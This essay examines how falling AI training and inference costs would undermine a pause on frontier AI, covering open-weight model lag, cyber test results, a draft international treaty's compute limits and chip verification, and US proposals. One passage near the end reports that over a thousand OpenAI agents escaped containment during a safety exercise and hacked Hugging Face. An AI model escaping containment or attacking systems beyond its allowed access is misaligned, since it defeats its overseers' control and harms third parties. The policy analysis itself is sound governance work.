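A model can also become more useful without any change to its weights. Some people who favour a moratorium on data centres warn that it would restrict only training and running models. People could still improve the software that lets a model use files and other programs, the instructions and background information it receives, and the tools that check its work. Most of these improvements are short programs or text files, which a government would struggle to detect or ban.

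Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much progress would remain if developers published the weights of today's best models and then stopped training new ones. People could still fine-tune the models with perhaps a hundredth of the original compute each year, improve the surrounding software, reorganise companies around AI, and make data centres more efficient. Guthmann leaves the question open and had not seen a good analysis of it.

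Such improvements lower the cost of a given capability whenever they let a cheap model do what previously took an expensive one. For example, a model might solve a problem half the time, with independent attempts and a program that reliably recognises a correct answer. Two attempts will then succeed 75% of the time, and three 87.5%. Falling inference costs make the extra attempts affordable, so the two kinds of progress reinforce each other.

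This kind of progress has limits. The easiest gains probably come first, testing new tools takes inference, and some methods, such as large teams of AI agents, may not work well until the underlying models improve. Even people who stress such progress accept that it may amount to only a factor of two or three for a given model. A one-time gain of that size equals about a year of algorithmic progress at the recent rate. It could matter more if it helped AI take over research tasks, because a training pause would then not completely freeze capability in Tadepalli's sense.

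### How long a thousandfold fall would take

If costs fall by a constant factor *f* each year, the time needed for a total fall of *R* is

*t* = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*f*)

For a thousandfold fall, which would turn a $1 million task into a $1,000 one, *R* is 1,000 and ln(*R*) is about 6.9. At 13x a year, ln(*f*) is about 2.56, so the fall takes 6.9 ÷ 2.56, or about 2.7 years. These are illustrations of different rates, not forecasts:

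| What continues | Annual fall factor | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the recent average | 13x | 2.7 years |
| Hardware and algorithmic efficiency | 3.9x | 5.1 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency only | 3x | 6.3 years |
| Hardware only | 1.3x | 26 years |

The 13x rate comes from Epoch AI and the other rates from Gundlach and colleagues, so the gap between the top two rows doesn't measure the effect of competition. The rate for algorithmic efficiency is also very uncertain. At Tadepalli's range of 1.5x to 7.5x a year, the decline would take anywhere from about 3.4 to 16 years through algorithmic efficiency alone.

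A constant rate is the least realistic part of the calculation. The fall for any one benchmark score slows as the score ages, and research may slow when compute stops growing. Suppose the rate halves every two years on a logarithmic scale. A fall that begins at 13x a year is then down to 3.6x a year after two years and 1.9x after four. The total fall by time *t* is

ln(total fall) = ln(*f*) × (*h* ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*))

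where *f* is the starting rate and *h* is the time in which the rate halves. The last bracket never reaches 1, so the total fall has an upper limit.

| Starting rate | Thousandfold fall at a constant rate | If the rate halves every four years | If the rate halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13x | 2.7 years | 3.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 3.9x | 5.1 years | 12 years | Never: the fall stops at about 51x |
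| 3x | 6.3 years | Never: the fall stops at about 570x | Never: the fall stops at about 24x |
| 1.3x | 26 years | Never: the fall stops at about 4.5x | Never: the fall stops at about 2.1x |

Slowing matters much more when the starting rate is low. At 13x a year, a rate that halves every two years delays the thousandfold fall by only about five years. At 3.9x, the same slowdown means the $1 million task never costs less than about $20,000. Roodman and Bye's figures for newly reached scores imply an even faster slowdown in the first two years, though from a much higher starting rate and with new models still arriving.

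## When a lower price gives more people access

Even a thousandfold fall in the cost of a task helps only people who can get a model that does it. People can get one by buying access from a company, running a copy of the weights, or training an equivalent model. Falling costs make all three more affordable, but each has obstacles besides cost.

| Route | What the user pays for | What can block it besides price |
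|---|---|---|
| Buying access | Tokens | The seller refuses, bans the user or withdraws the model |
| Running the weights | Chips for inference | The weights are secret, or the model is too large for the user's machines |
| Training an equivalent | Chips for experiments and training | Lack of data, skilled staff or knowledge of the methods |

### Buying access from a provider

Price is hardly an obstacle to some dangerous uses, even when the capability is new. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this network as better protected than the one in an earlier test and as having no deliberately planted way in.

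*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had a median cost of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected models to keep failing the test for much longer.

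If the cost fell 13x a year, the $168 run would cost about $13 a year later. Hardly anyone who wanted to break into a company's network could afford $13 but not $168, so the lower price would give few new attackers access. A real attack may cost more, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But a criminal group could easily pay even ten times the price.

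The seller stops ordinary customers from buying such a run. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and warns that the results do not show what the models would do in public use. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, and withdraw the model.

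A price cut leaves those controls in place. It may even strengthen them a little, since the programs that screen requests are often AI models too, and cheaper inference lets a company screen more of its traffic. However, the controls work only if every company selling the capability applies them. When falling costs let a dozen companies offer equally capable models, a user banned by one can try the others.

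### Running published or stolen weights

People who run their own copy of a model don't need anyone's permission. AISI points out that they can remove its safeguards and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. They still need the weights of a capable enough model, so their access depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

AISI's July estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities came from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws or breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

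The second kind of test was a long simulated attack on a company network. One had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had few such networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests.

The open models were also much cheaper than the closed ones they matched. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro 28 cents, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. (These figures use the developers' own list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other companies.)

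The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. On cyber tasks, CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, as AISI had on its short tasks. In its full assessment, CAISI found it still significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

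Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag for any single model is less certain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 152, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, which is wide enough to change the estimated lag by months.

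Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows that in October 2026 the top open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In a separate study that month, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. No seller could have prevented this by withdrawing the model, because its weights were already public.

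*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) is another tracker, based on the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines several benchmarks. For each open model, it finds the date when a closed model first scored at least as well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

| What the test covers | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
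| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| General ability of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | AISI | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, July 2026 | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

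The lag is therefore between four months and a little over six months, and it seems greater for long or unusual tasks than for general benchmarks. Open models may do best on the kinds of tests their developers had in mind.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

Many of the largest open-weight models need specialised machines, which a government could find more easily than a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 with the best models of any size. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

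*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) covers a more expensive machine, Apple's top laptop, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026. In that time, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. According to yaroslavvb's figures, the best open model of any size scored 51 in June and the best closed model scored 60. If the two sources used comparable versions of the index, the best model the laptop could run was only slightly behind the best open model of any size.

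The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 40 on the index is not in any clear sense twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The laptop ran a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with heavily rounded weights. If the score of 47 belongs to the full version, the copy on the laptop was probably weaker.

A thief who stole the weights of a leading closed model probably could not run them at home. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, eight times the laptop's memory, and a leading closed model may well be as large. The thief would need to rent or buy a small cluster, or compress the model, which would reduce its quality.

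### Whether the lag would close if the frontier stopped

The measured lag is the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. As yaroslavvb notes, this is different from the distance to the best closed model, which in June was still nine points ahead of GLM-5.2. The lag is therefore not a forecast of how long open developers would need to catch up if frontier development paused.

*How far behind are open models?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time open models took to match a closed model's score, from a forward-looking one, the time they will take. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached one score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but nobody could have known how long that would take when o1-preview came out. Nor can anyone know today how long open models will take to reach the scores that only closed models have reached, which are the ones that matter most for a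 pause. The article also notes that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. Because researchers usually test closed models more often, this may make the lag look longer than it is.

Open models may take longer to catch up this time than they did last time. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the 32-step attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

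A pause's effect on the gap between open and closed developers depends on whom it stops. If it stopped only the leading closed developers, open developers would keep training and, on recent trends, would reach the paused level in about four to seven months, or perhaps a year for the hardest skills. If it stopped everybody, the gap would stay roughly the same. If it stopped only large training runs, the result would be somewhere in between, with open developers catching up as fast as better methods let them match the leaders with less compute.

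Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral about open-weight AI, partly because closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If the closed models were safe and the open ones were not, defenders would have six months to use the closed models to warn people and prepare defences. A pause on the leaders alone would use up that lead, while a pause on everyone would preserve it and let defenders keep using the better closed models for as long as the pause lasted.

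### Training an equivalent model

A group that can't buy, download or steal a model can try to train an equally good one. That cost is falling too, but researchers disagree about how fast.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that nearly agree. Carlsmith used an eight-month halving time, which is equivalent to 2.8x a year. Gundlach and colleagues derived 3x from open-model prices, and in 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about 4x. The 3x figure is for inference, so it supports the other two only indirectly.

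The disputed high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The post measures "catch-up", meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls after that model is first built. This is close to the question a pause raises. The post applies the threshold method to training compute instead of price, fitting a separate line for every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis index.

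The slopes, weighted by how much the author trusted each level, average 1.76 powers of ten a year, or about 57x, which is the 60x in the title. The median slope is 1.21, or 16x a year. The estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3x covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

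The first objection was that the results vary too much between levels, from under 9x a year at one to about 30,000x at another. The 30,000x series begins with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. The gap arose because Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point, not because anyone discovered a much better method that week. Without Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the average falls from 57x to 44x, but the median stays at 16x. One critic had expected these two models to account for most of the result, but accepted that they did not.

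Other objections are harder to answer. As with prices, leaked questions and tuning to the tests may inflate newer models' scores. The method also counts training compute but not inference compute, so a reasoning model that thinks for longer appears to need less compute for the same ability. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. But it wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to use.

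Ho and colleagues tried much the same method in a later paper but considered it unreliable. Their estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The 60x post's author doesn't fully believe that figure either, and expects about 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x. When asked to forecast the fall for one particular score, the critic chose about 13x. The post's author and the critic disagree less about the likely rate than about how much to trust the method.

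| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | About 3x | 6.3 years |
| Amodei's guess | About 4x | 5.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues, catch-up method | About 10x | 3.0 years |
| MIRI, median of all levels | 16x | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, author's expectation for the next year | 20x | 2.3 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 1.7 years |

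At 16x a year, Carlsmith's rogue developer with a tenth of the paused leader's compute would catch up in ten months instead of 2.2 years.

In a review of the evidence, Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed for the same capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some assumptions could change some of its estimates by close to a factor of ten. A yearly drop of around tenfold seems a reasonable guess for catching up on benchmarks while the leaders are still working, but it is probably too high for a pause, because some of the catch-up comes from distillation and from copying what the leaders have shown to be possible. Followers could still learn from a paused model if it were on sale, but not if its developer had withheld it.

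Epoch AI also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, followers need the data as well as the ideas, and a leader can keep data secret more easily than a simple idea. A follower also has to pay for experiments as well as the final training run, and a group without experienced staff would probably waste more of its compute. For these reasons, training is the slowest of the three routes, but it is the only one that sellers and security guards can't block.

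### One copy or many thousands

So far the question has been whether somebody can get a capability at all, and for some harms that is enough. A single successful attack on a hospital's network does damage, and a single good answer about a biological weapon might too. Other harms depend on how much of the capability a person can use. Automating AI research, for instance, would take thousands of copies of a model working for months.

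The Zero Energy figures give a rough idea of the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, a thousand copies working around the clock for a year would cost about $96 million. Research would use tokens at a different rate from hacking, so this is only a guide to the scale. The table shows how both costs would change over two years at rates discussed earlier.

| Use | Now | After two years at 1.3x a year | At 3.9x | At 13x |
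|---|---|---|---|---|
| One median run | $168 | $99 | $11 | $1 |
| A thousand copies for a year | $96 million | $57 million | $6.3 million | $570,000 |

The rate of decline hardly affects who could make the attempt in the first row, but in the second it determines whether a wealthy individual could afford it or only a large company could. How fast costs fall during a pause therefore matters most for harms that need many copies.

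In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) works out what follows when a model needs a lot of inference to perform well. The chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run many copies of it, and Amodei has put the number in the millions. If developers get further gains by having each copy do a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

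Suppose each copy of a model needed 100 times as much computing power to run. Chips that once ran a million copies would run 10,000, and someone who stole the model and had a thousandth of the chips could run 10 copies instead of 1,000. Getting the weights for free would save little, because nearly all of the expense is in running the model. Ord concludes that heavy inference needs make open weights somewhat less useful and somewhat less dangerous, and make protecting closed weights somewhat less important.

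People who want excellent results on only a few tasks, such as getting the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, are an exception. Heavy inference needs may increase the risk from them, because extra computing could bring more of the available models up to the required level. According to estimates that Ord cites, a tenfold increase in inference can improve results as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, although the gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases. Extra inference helps most with tasks where the user can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. GLM-5.2's stall in the simulated attack may be a case where more tokens no longer helped.

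Ord's scenario, in which pre-training advances slowly and the gains come from inference, looks a lot like a training pause. Its protection would shrink as inference got cheaper, because a hundredfold fall in cost cancels a hundredfold increase in the amount of inference needed. Costs would take 22 months to fall that far at 13x a year, 3.4 years at 3.9x, and more than 17 years if only hardware improved, at 1.3x a year.

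An argument from November 2026 applies similar reasoning to self-improvement. People with an open model have the weights but lack the compute to run the thousands of copies and the experiments that might produce a better model, and then a better one after that. So if self-improvement is the main danger, open models are a much smaller problem than the leading labs. A shortage of chips supports this. In June 2026, Stewart reported an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, so anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies would have to outbid paying customers.

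The argument is persuasive when applied to hobbyists and small companies, but weaker when applied to a large cloud company or a government that already owns the chips and lacks only a good model, which published weights would supply.

### Whether small budgets would catch up

By contrast, a theoretical paper from MIT, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), predicts that developers with little money will end up with models almost as good as the leader's. It compares a leader whose training budget keeps growing with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000.

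The reasoning starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates training compute *C* to a model's loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts text:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

A lower loss is better, and no amount of compute brings it below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so each further improvement is smaller. The paper assumes that each year, hardware provides 1.4x as much compute per dollar and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8x as effective. Both developers get the combined gain of 3.9x a year, and the leader's spending also grows 3.57x a year.

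If *C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap between the two losses after *t* years is

gap = 1070 × [(3.92^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)]

where 14 is 3.92 × 3.57. With *C*₀ at 10²⁰ operations, as in the paper, the formula gives these results:

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
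| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 |

The leader's advantage peaks after just over three years and then shrinks, even though its budget keeps growing. By year 20, that budget would about equal the world's yearly output, so its growth would have to slow long before then, and the gap would close faster. The timing depends on the scaling law used. With the exponent from an older law, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about 10 years.

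For people who only want to run a model, the paper predicts even faster convergence. It assumes that inference gets 9x cheaper each year, the slowest rate that Cottier's team found. A user whose costs fall tenfold can run a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about a hundred times as much training compute. This continues until the user can afford the best available model. Under the later estimates of 5x to 13x a year, convergence would still happen, but at a different time.

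The evidence is mixed on whether other models are catching up with the best ones. Gundlach and his co-authors found that models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be steady or growing. Epoch AI's index does not show open models catching up either, since their lag grew from three months to four.

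The paper assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. It leaves open whether the result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as the newest ones increasingly do. The theory also depends on what "almost as good" means, and the paper acknowledges that a tiny difference in loss may matter a lot when models compete. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, while GPT-6 Astra got in on every completed run. A modest lead on average may determine whether an attack or a defence works at all.

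A pause by the leading developer would let the meek developer catch up completely, which the theory does not require. Suppose the leader in the table stopped in year 10, after a $336 million training run. If chips and algorithms kept improving at the assumed rates, $1,000 would buy an equally good model about nine years later. Without a pause, the gap between their models would become very small but never reach zero.

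Ord's analysis is compatible with this, because it covers how many copies of a model someone can run, and the MIT paper covers how good each copy is. A person with $1,000 might one day have a model nearly as good as the best but be able to run only a few copies, while a large company runs millions.

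## How pause proposals allow for falling costs

A pause needs a rule that inspectors can check, and the most detailed proposals limit the compute used in a training run. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. MIRI researchers would have preferred to limit abilities directly in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

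A fixed compute limit weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a law forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and better methods make each operation three times as effective every year. After three years, the largest legal run could produce a model that would have required 27 times as many operations (3 × 3 × 3) at the start. To hold legal models to their original capability, the government would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² operations.

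The table repeats the calculation for three rates from earlier sections. The lowest is a long-run estimate that assumes experimental compute is frozen while research staff keep growing. The 3x rate is the usual estimate, and 10x is a rough figure for catching up on benchmarks.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth after three years | Limit that would hold results constant |
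|---|---|---|
| 1.35x | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 3x | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10x | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |

A compute limit that keeps falling eventually reaches amounts that anyone can buy. Governments can delay this by restricting research that makes training more efficient. They can also register chips, so that nobody gathers many in secret, and guard the weights of existing models.

### Who would lower the limit

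The draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and its drafters expect it to last for decades if necessary. The treaty sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
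| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The drafters set it low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, the buffer would not last long. A run at the limit could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match what a run at the limit can achieve today.

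The treaty therefore allows changes to its thresholds. The head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. If methods improved 3x a year, the two governments would have to agree every year to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level to keep it equally effective.

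An automatic schedule that lowered the limit each year unless the council voted to stop it would hold up better if the council deadlocked, but it might lower the limit too far if research had slowed. The coalition would have some evidence for deciding how fast to lower the limit, because its inspectors would see the medium-sized runs and could track how capable models of a given size were becoming.

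The drafters cite arms treaties as a precedent for numerical limits, such as the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But that cap applied to the explosion itself, so better bomb designs didn't weaken it. A compute limit applies to an input, so it becomes less effective as better methods get more out of the same amount of compute.

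### Restricting research

The drafters call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them. If the computing power needed for training fell 3x a year for long enough, ordinary consumer computers could train dangerous AI. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

They also worry about sudden advances. They cite one estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. Steady progress would give inspectors time to notice that the limits were failing, but a jump of that size might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

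The treaty would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. The technical body would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under supervision.

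Enforcement would rely more on tracking people than on tracking machines. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The list of approved methods would also help, because an unfamiliar technique in a monitored run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

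Limits on hardware would not be enough on their own. Half of the methods in Peter Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100 chips to develop, and the treaty would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored. A researcher willing to break the law could therefore repeat much of the field's past work without appearing on any register.

These rules are meant to restrain training, but they would also slow the fall in inference costs. The chip restrictions would remove most of the 1.3x annual cost reduction that comes from better hardware. Developers could still train small, efficient models, but the compute limit would allow little of the extra training that makes such models cheap to run. The four kinds of restricted work do not include software for serving existing models, so engineers could keep making those models cheaper to run unless the technical body widened the list.

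### Keeping track of smaller groups of chips

Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Each country would have 120 days to gather its chips and submit a register, and would then update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

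The drafters picked 16 H100s partly because of how long a secret training run would take. On their assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, which is longer than most people would wait for a single run.

That protection depends on training methods not improving. If they become 3x more efficient each year, after three years the same 16 chips could train an equally good model in 27 days instead of two years. To keep the time at two years, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit, reaching one chip after about two and a half years. The limit would reach one chip after nine years if progress were 1.35x a year, and after only 14 months if it were 10x. The drafters expect that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, but at 3x a year that would offset less than eight months of progress.

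Small groups of chips are also harder to find. The drafters think that intelligence services could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 in a little over four years.

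*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024, lists better algorithms and distributed training among the main obstacles to checking any agreement. Distributed training links separate sites so that they work on one model. As developers get better at it, several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could do the work of one very large one, and inspectors might have to watch even relatively small sites. The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings, since few companies make the chips.

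One of its more promising ideas is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an external link that could carry little more than text. That would be enough to run a model for customers, but training across several groups requires them to exchange far more data, so the slow link would make it impractical. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anybody's code.

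This method also weakens with time. On the treaty drafters' figures for chip speed, 128 isolated H100s would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If training efficiency tripled each year for three years, the same chips could then train an equally good model in about 11 months, provided it fitted in their memory. The coalition would have to isolate chips in smaller and smaller groups, which would eventually interfere with running large models.

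Technology might make inspection easier. The paper estimates that engineers could take less than two years to design and test a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and report on its use. They could then fit it to existing chips. But the paper also found that most verification methods needed years of development. A year later, the treaty's drafters knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring built into chips, so their plan starts with on-site inspectors.

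### Models that already exist

The draft treaty limits how much anyone may improve an old model. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, its owner could add at most a thousandth of that in one further run. The treaty does not try to take published models away from people, because its drafters consider that infeasible. Companies could keep selling their existing services from monitored data centres.

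That trade-off is reasonable if existing models are safe to run. The drafters warn that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, or do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control inference as well as training. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive, and possibly unworkable. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to require such controls.

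The case for not restricting inference has weakened since then. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. If that is right, a treaty signed now would need some of the inference controls that this one was meant to avoid. Falling inference costs would make those controls harder to enforce, because each year a secret research project could run more copies of an old model on the same unregistered chips.

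Model weights are easier to contain while they are still secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests securing a model's weights well enough to keep them inside one data centre, and closely monitoring everything the data centre does. Inspectors could then watch every copy of the model.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The US bill relies on a definition of ability, while the draft treaty relies on compute. The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The sponsors' summary describes no compute limit and doesn't mention open-weight models or falling costs.

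A definition based on ability has an advantage when costs are falling, because Congress would never have to update a numerical threshold. A superintelligence that cost $1 million to train would be just as illegal as one that cost $10 billion. Sanders and Casar also cover systems that people can "easily" modify to reach the banned level. As tools for modifying models improve, more models would fit that description, so the rule might tighten without a new vote.

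The disadvantage is that the government may learn of a violation too late. An inspector can count chips before a training run begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The new federal agency would need to watch only a few companies while such a system costs billions, but thousands if the cost fell to a few million. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and the forced closure of companies, but these penalties would deter only people who expect to get caught.

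The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but this would work only if the agency could find every copy. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to address developers abroad.

This is partly because the sponsors seem mainly concerned about loss of control, and cheap copies of older models matter less to that kind of danger. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

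### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that developers can build it safely. He wants a slower pace instead. In Part 1, he estimated that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

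He proposes that US law should require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company and a slower pace of development. It should also set a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Nobody could use a significantly more capable model to make future frontier models more capable for perhaps 60 to 90 days after its developer finishes it. The proposed wording would not stop anyone from using the new model to make an existing capability cheaper.

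Unlike a pause, these rules would let the leading companies keep improving their models and so stay ahead of their followers.

In July 2026, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He argued that a US ban on Chinese open models would do little about the real threat, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

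Amodei's alternative is to make strong models harder to build outside the reach of US law. In its July position on open-weight models, Anthropic called for tight limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Anthropic says distillation cannot give China models as good as the best American ones but can bring China's models to within a few months of them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chip exports and chip security that Amodei supports.

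These measures would slow two of the ways followers catch up. They would have less effect on better training methods and none on models that are already public. Amodei's position on open weights implies that developers will release more such models, as long as they judge them safe.

### Waiting periods and caps on research compute

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the waiting period would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

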